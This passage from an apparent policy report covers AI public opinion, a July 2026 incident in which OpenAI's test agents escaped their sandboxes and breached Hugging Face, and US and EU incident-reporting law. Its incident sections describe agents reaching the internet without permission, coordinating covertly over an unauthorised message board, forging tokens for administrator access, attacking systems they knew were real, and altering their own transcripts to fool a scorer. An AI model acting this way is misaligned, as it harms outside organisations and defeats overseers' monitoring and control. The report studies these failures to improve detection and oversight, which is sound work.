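The share who think AI is developing too fast was also high before the breach. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May. After the breach, an AP-NORC poll put it at 64%, the Los Angeles Times reported. The pollsters worded the question differently, and Pew offered a "not sure" option that 16% chose, so these figures can't show whether the share rose or fell slightly.

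Some measures did rise. Unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk was ten points higher after the summer than in December 2025, but much else happened in between. In September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The August and September polls both came after OpenAI's disclosure. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

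By late September, any effect of the breach was hard to separate from the effects of later news. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The polls therefore can't show how long any effect of the breach lasted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished a national survey on 19 July, the day before OpenAI linked the breach to its agents. Repeating those questions within a week or two would have given a before-and-after comparison much less affected by other news.

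Opinion about AI can move quickly. Pew Research Center found that in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By August 2023 the share was 52%, and it then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the share of voters who said the US government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026.

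Overall opinion can also stay stable while the parties move in opposite directions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest was about 46% both in late 2024 and in August 2026, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The breach is unlikely to have caused this, because the parties were already moving apart. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats by May 2026, compared with 1 point in 2024.

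### What people want done

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the breach. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% thought the government had done too little. By October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, Reuters reported.

Safety requirements are the most popular specific policy. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but Quinnipiac also found strong support for safety standards.

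Support for a pause depends on what respondents think would end it. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one. Together, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, but fewer than half of those people chose a stop. Very few people want to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

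Polls on banning superintelligence also need careful interpretation. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of 2,000 adults opposed developing human-level AI until developers could prove it safe and controllable. The institute, which campaigns for such limits, also found that majorities considered AI's benefits a good reason to develop these systems and its risks a good reason not to. Because the opposition was conditional on proof of safety, it doesn't show support for a permanent ban.

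The evidence on shutdown powers is weaker. Engagious's participants supported requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but people who support that requirement may not want a government to decide when to use the switch. Liability also needs its own question, because someone who favours safety tests may not think that a developer should pay when a customer misuses its model.

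It is harder to settle who should be in charge, because most people trust neither companies nor the government. In Quinnipiac University Poll's survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that even more people in a Pew survey lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (67%) than in companies' ability to develop it responsibly (59%). This distrust may help explain why "independent" standards are so popular. Conservatives in Engagious's groups also accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy.

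### When a policy has a cost

Support for safety stays high when pollsters mention slower progress or competition with other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between care and speed. The polls from September 2026 asked similar questions.

| Choice | Source | For safety | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% | 9% |
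| A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Balara | 80% | 20% |
| Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the world | The Straits Times | 73% | 23% |

These results don't show how much support a policy loses when a question mentions a drawback, because none of the polls asked a comparable group about the same policy without the drawback. The figures may also be lower because people had to choose between two goals instead of answering yes or no. Many people want both goals, even though a government may have to choose between them. CBS News found that most Americans want AI development to slow down, but most also think the US must develop AI faster than China.

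The drawbacks in these questions are also remote. Slower development would feel different to someone who is waiting for a medical treatment or whose pension depends on AI shares. To measure this, a pollster could randomly assign people to versions of a question that mention no drawback, a national one or a personal one. Advocates who rely on the 86% without such a test may find that support falls once opponents publicize the drawbacks.

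### AI in the November 2026 midterms

AI affected the midterm campaign, mainly through opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

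Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers or related construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The article is by survey researchers who polled 1,000 adults in August. Among respondents who opposed a data center in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

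This doesn't prove that data centers changed votes. President Trump strongly supported building them, so voters who disliked him may have turned against data centers for that reason. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but still voted mainly for Republicans.

There is even less evidence that fear of catastrophe decided votes. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Few Americans thought either party would handle AI better than the other, according to the Los Angeles Times, so even voters who cared most about extinction may have had no clear choice.

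## Noticing an incident: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 breach about a week before OpenAI did, even though the agents behind it were OpenAI's and ran on its computers. By the time OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests, Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, and it was too late for OpenAI to limit the harm. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the same behaviour as early as late May.

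### The sequence of events

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes to contain them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and, for Hugging Face's side, mainly from Dubach's summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

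| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after an outage, and agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | Earliest agent activity that Hugging Face later recovered, on an outside company's systems |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
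| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face when the alert came on 19 July.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's technical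 timeline covers about 17,600 actions. That is a minimum, because the timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

Agents also falsified part of the record of their own activity in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents' written reasoning suggests they were meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different logs. Either way, investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent cannot change, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

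### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the breach from a combination of warning signs, picked out by a language model it uses to separate real signs of intrusion from everyday noise in its security data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work at first because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weights model on its own computers, and recommends that other companies have one ready before they need it.

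The agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face still did not cut them off until the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. The alerts that OpenAI received on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. A developer that leaves tests running over a weekend needs someone on duty with the authority to stop them.

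OpenAI found out partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned a separate episode, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the breach. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same agents. Without the attack on its own network, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and might eventually have traced the agents itself.

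In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alert, but the statement doesn't mention that the alert concerned a different attack or that Hugging Face's reply helped make the connection. Anyone judging a company's claim to have detected an incident should ask what set off the alert and when the company identified the victim.

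### The warning signs that OpenAI missed

In its August summary, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Staff had noticed parts of the problem on three occasions before the breach:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
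- **27 June:** Responders traced an alert about agents scanning the research network to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but advised that the test could continue.
- **4–5 July:** Agents overloaded a shared software service until it failed. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July.

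The July outage was the last good opportunity to prevent the breach. OpenAI repaired the specific weakness, but agents reached the internet by another route within about a day of the restart. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But one team at the company had seen it in May, and responders had seen it again in June.

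The staff involved have a partial defence. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert may seem routine, and a company that stopped a test at every alert would learn little about its models. But the agents were assigned to attack particular pieces of test software, which did not include OpenAI's shared systems. A responder can tell an incident from normal testing by checking whether an agent has touched anything outside its assigned target. By that standard, all three occasions justified a pause.

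OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would detect a new kind of incident, because OpenAI improved them knowing how this one had happened. An alert also achieves little if staff don't act on it, as happened on 27 June.

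### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models in the breach. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This may be the most useful change, because it applies even when staff are unsure whether the alert is real.

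OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. An hour's delay would have been tolerable then, but faster agents could get further in that time. The rule also works only if people follow it. If California is right that a training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape on 20 September, either that alert did not count as severe or the rule failed.

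Other changes address the failure to share information. OpenAI is writing criteria for when staff must escalate a concern, including when agents coordinate without authorisation, and is clarifying who may stop or restart a run. It is also adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its alarms work. An outside assessor could ask how many of these probes staff caught and how long it took them.

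Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The July agents wrote openly about cheating, even when they planned to deceive the scorer. A future model might not, so developers also need alarms triggered by actions, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden system.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for up to about three months. The first two victims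 it reached had not noticed the access either.

Spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved them, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. Anthropic says real-time monitoring, or checking every internet connection before the tests began, would have helped.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of its test environment, because a misconfiguration in the environment, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular, had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. This explanation is more convincing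 for some runs than for others. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained access to several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs of that test, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack. A newer research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, but that is a single case.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and the model exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and the model had not escaped a sandbox. A fault at one supplier thus affected two developers. A developer that hires an outside tester can check the isolation itself by trying to reach the internet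 from inside the test environment before any model runs there.

Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking exactly when and how it had first detected the activity. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, was "taken aback" by how long all three developers took to notice.

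Better isolation would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. When a test allows internet access, testers have to rely on monitoring to catch such actions.

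These cases are a poor basis for ranking developers by safety. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and a developer that has disclosed none may not have looked.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Some experts reject the description of the July agents as "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the system did what OpenAI asked and found a way to cheat (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

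Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. Much of this disagreement is about what "rogue" means. An agent can break into another company without malice. The breach was a loss of control in the sense that matters to a responder, because the agents exceeded their limits and OpenAI did not promptly stop them.

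Woodward's comments appeared on 22 July, before the public knew that hundreds of agents had cooperated. Later evidence supports part of his view. The agents were trying to pass their test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI and Hugging Face at first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. This was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

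Other findings fit less well with the idea that the agents only did as OpenAI asked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. A few refused. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot fully judge what the agents disobeyed.

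Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the breach a major warning shot, speaking for herself, not METR. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". Cotra is concerned about the change from earlier known cases of cheating, which mostly involved single agents taking shortcuts on their own tests, to July, when hundreds of agents worked together for days. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but she fears that more capable ones could keep a hidden presence inside an AI company.

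One can accept the facts and still doubt the forecast, which assumes a short trend will continue. The test conditions also mattered. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software setup. That is more reassuring about the public product than about internal testing, where developers deliberately remove safeguards to measure what a model can do.

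## Reporting an incident to the authorities

By 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared service on the company's network. SB 53 is the only US state law now in force that requires frontier developers to report AI safety incidents. It probably did not require OpenAI to tell California about this one, because nobody had died or been injured. The law probably still did not require a report on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

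### Who must report, and how fast

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

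New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident but allow only 72 hours to report one. According to IRMI, the 72 hours in New York start once a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This may matter as much as the shorter deadline, because a developer in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating.

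Lawyers disagree on the threshold in New York's definition of catastrophic risk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put it at 100 people, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act uses California's definition, which sets it at more than 50. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, with some duties delayed until 2028. The summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) leaves it unclear whether incident reporting is one of the delayed duties, so a developer should prepare for it to apply in 2027.

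The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. In both cases, a "serious incident" means harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It is unclear whether the July breach would count under the rules for general-purpose models. Access to customer data might infringe fundamental rights, but OpenAI had never put the main model on the EU market.

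Members of the US House of Representatives have proposed three federal reporting duties. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover developers that the Commerce Department designates. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover every frontier developer. It is meant to override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would combine a reporting duty with emergency shutdown powers.

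| Law or bill | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Is harm necessary? | Who may read the report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Yes, except for deception of the developer | The office, which may pass it to the governor, legislature, state agencies or federal government | **In force** since January 2026 |
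| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | As in California | The office, which may pass it to other government bodies | Passed; starts January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers to the emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | As in California | The agency and the attorney general | Passed; starts January 2027 or 2028 |
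| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" to the European AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes | The AI Office and national authorities | **In force** since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | 15 days; less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Yes | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
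| AI Incident Reporting Act | Designated developers to the Commerce Department | 7 days; faster for imminent or ongoing serious harm | No | Federal agencies; congressional leaders learn of each report | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers to the Commerce Department | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Not for loss of control, access to model weights or deception | The department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Proposed |
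| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology to Homeland Security | 15 days | Not for loss of control or concealment | Homeland Security | Proposed |

### Testing the July breach against SB 53

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. Three require actual harm, and the breach clearly does not qualify as any of those.

| Reportable event | Does the July breach qualify? |
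|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody died or suffered an injury. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No. The damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without injury to anyone. |
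| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. |

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach might meet some conditions of the deception category, but probably not all. They did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had used every available means to solve their tasks.

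Part of the answer to that question is in the August reports. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to run one command while their transcript showed another. But the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI could argue that a test's scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring".

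An earlier event in OpenAI's technical report is a better example of deceiving a control. On 26 June, an agent submitted a forged access token to the shared software service, and a flaw in the service turned it into valid administrator credentials. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or require the target to be a person. But if a forged token counts, so does much ordinary hacking, and a court might hesitate to read the law that broadly.

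The exclusion for evaluations is a weaker defence for OpenAI than some coverage suggests. It applies only to the deception category, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on assigned targets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless describes the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Some earlier misbehaviour also happened outside evaluations. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to break out to the internet because its spreadsheet task relied on files it could not reach.

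Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest condition to meet, and it still is. The August reports strengthen the case that it was met, since they show hundreds of agents working together and running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. But the law also requires a link to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it gives no baseline for measuring an increase. The agents behaved this way far less often under ChatGPT's normal settings. OpenAI could cite this in its defence, but the law covers risks from development as well as from released products.

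The August findings make a report easier to justify but not clearly mandatory. Politico reported that the breach fell outside the state's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer in doubt could still file, but the form discourages this by requiring an explanation of why the incident qualifies. For the deception category, the developer must tell the state in writing that the model has shown an increased risk of catastrophe.

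### What a report could have achieved

If each deadline had run from 19 July, when OpenAI detected the attack on its own network, every report would have come after Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. That would not be true if the deadlines had run from one of the earlier alerts.

| Deadline | From the alert of 27 June | From the alert of 5 July | From discovery on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
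| 24 hours | 28 June | 6 July | 20 July |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 8 July | 22 July |
| 7 days | 4 July | 12 July | 26 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 20 July | 3 August |

Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A 72-hour report on what responders found on 5 July would have reached the government three days before that, and even a seven-day report on the June alert would have arrived in time. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a harmless loss of control at all, so which events had to be reported mattered more than how quickly. The 24-hour row is the least realistic, since the state laws reserve that deadline for imminent danger to life.

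An early report might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand why the agents' message board mattered, so they could not have explained it. An official would also have had to read the report, understand it and persuade OpenAI to delay the tests, which resumed on 7 July.

A report made after an attack can still help other victims. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service. A government agency could check that the developer had contacted everyone affected. It could also warn companies that use the same vulnerable software, tell other developers what to look for, and order or request that logs be preserved. Some of the attack may also still be under way. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, for example, continued after 13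 July.

SB 53's 15-day deadline is also hard to apply to an incident whose nature becomes clear only gradually. The outside investigators first worked at OpenAI from 29 to 31 July. If the company learned of the transcript tampering only on 31 July, and that discovery made the breach reportable, it could argue that it had until 15 August to report. Arnold and Llerena object to this arrangement because a developer must investigate an incident to find out whether it has to report it, when the report is meant to start that investigation. They suggest that the developer send a simple notice first and the details once the incident is under control.

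### Choosing which events to report

A high reporting threshold limits the work for developers and for the agency that reads their reports, but a government would hear about an AI system killing 50 people even without a report. Arnold and Llerena therefore favour reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Developers would have little extra work if the form stayed as short as California's. OpenAI would have had to write one brief description for each of the 80 or so losses of control that California attributes to it. Working out which of them mattered would take much more effort, and an understaffed agency could miss a warning, as OpenAI's responders did in June.

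Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Their candidates include unexpected events, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. The July breach and the May escape to the internet would both plainly qualify. But whether an event is unexpected depends on what the company expected, which outsiders can't easily check. A developer whose agents had already escaped ten times could truthfully say it expected another escape. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events may become less important to report once experts understand them, but events that experts understand can still be seriously dangerous.

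The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids much of this problem by listing behaviour that staff can observe, such as attempts to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It also covers near misses, in which serious harm was likely but was prevented by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's actions. The July incident, in which Hugging Face cut off the agents, could count as a near miss, but only if the agents would otherwise have gone on to threaten national security or public safety.

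Exceptions for testing need as much care as the list of events. The AI Kill Switch Act covers loss of control and concealment, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test throughout. The state could reply that the test effectively ended when the agents entered another company's servers. A clearer exception would apply only while a model stays inside its test environment and attacks its assigned targets.

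Legislators could leave such details to an agency, and Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited powers to update the rules. But delegating can be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar problem, because it makes "loss of control" reportable without defining it. A safer approach is to put a short list of observable events in the law and let an agency add to it. The list could start with an agent reaching a network it should not be able to reach, entering an outsider's system, gaining administrator rights without permission or altering its own logs.

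### Confidential and public reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Few companies train frontier models, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may still reveal which one was involved.

Secrecy is easiest to defend in the first days after an incident. OpenAI's agents had compromised a software service made by JFrog, and OpenAI told JFrog about a vulnerability on 6 July. Publishing the details before JFrog had a fix would have helped other attackers. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, especially if the government can't use their reports against them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar governments from using a report in an enforcement action against the developer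 that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. A prosecutor could still prove the same facts with independent evidence.

But OpenAI's public disclosure of the July breach led Anthropic to search its own records and find three incidents. A confidential report to California would not have prompted that search unless the state had passed on a warning. Outside experts also raised questions about the sandbox, the agents' instructions and the speed of OpenAI's response. Those questions might never have come up if OpenAI had only filed a four-item form.

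The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential and give Congress and the president only anonymised summaries. Yet one of its sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, said the breach "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A law could combine confidentiality and openness by requiring a confidential notice within days and a public account once the developer has repaired the weakness, with a fixed deadline so that repairs can't delay publication indefinitely.

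Whoever receives a report must also be able to share it with people who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, because the federal government would probably lead the response to a national security threat. The EU AI Act allows its authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

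### OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53

A company that must report the incidents it discovers has a reason not to look hard for them. OpenAI proposed a partial remedy on 21 August, when it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service, which began about two weeks earlier and gave the company a better opportunity to prevent the breach. SB 53 also already applies to models in internal use, and its reporting form covers them. The breach fell outside the law's clearer categories because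 they require injury or enormous damage, so monitoring without a lower reporting threshold would leave much of the reporting gap in place.

The proposal was a change of position for OpenAI. It had opposed California's first AI safety bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has followed the company's lobbying, mocked its account of that history but welcomed the proposal. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

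In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the extra rules could shield OpenAI from competition because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for staff and monitoring. He accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that start-ups often can't absorb the compliance costs that large firms can. OpenAI also says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed research.

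His objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting, because monitoring thousands of agents takes far more computing power than filing a four-item report. SB 53 also covers only developers that train models above its computing threshold, so neither duty would apply to most start-ups. California could exempt the few small companies above the threshold from monitoring by limiting that duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, or it could let those companies share an outside monitoring service. The exemption would leave some dangerous models unmonitored.

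The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through in time. Neither Newsom's office nor Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, answered Politico's questions about the request. If legislators did not act before the session ended, the proposal needs a new bill. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 is no substitute, because it must cover the definitions of frontier models and developers but does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

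### Voluntary databases

Researchers and journalists can look up many incidents without relying on government reports. The AI Incident Database collects cases that members of the public submit, mostly from news coverage, and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. Both are useful for finding examples of a type of harm or checking whether something similar has happened before.

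Neither can include an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. No journalist could have reported Anthropic's April case before Anthropic found it in July. News coverage also varies by country, language and subject. A rise in the number of entries may mean more incidents, more use of AI or more reporters covering AI, so the totals are a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. An analyst would also need the number of uses without an incident to estimate a rate, and companies seldom publish that number.

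### Whistleblowers

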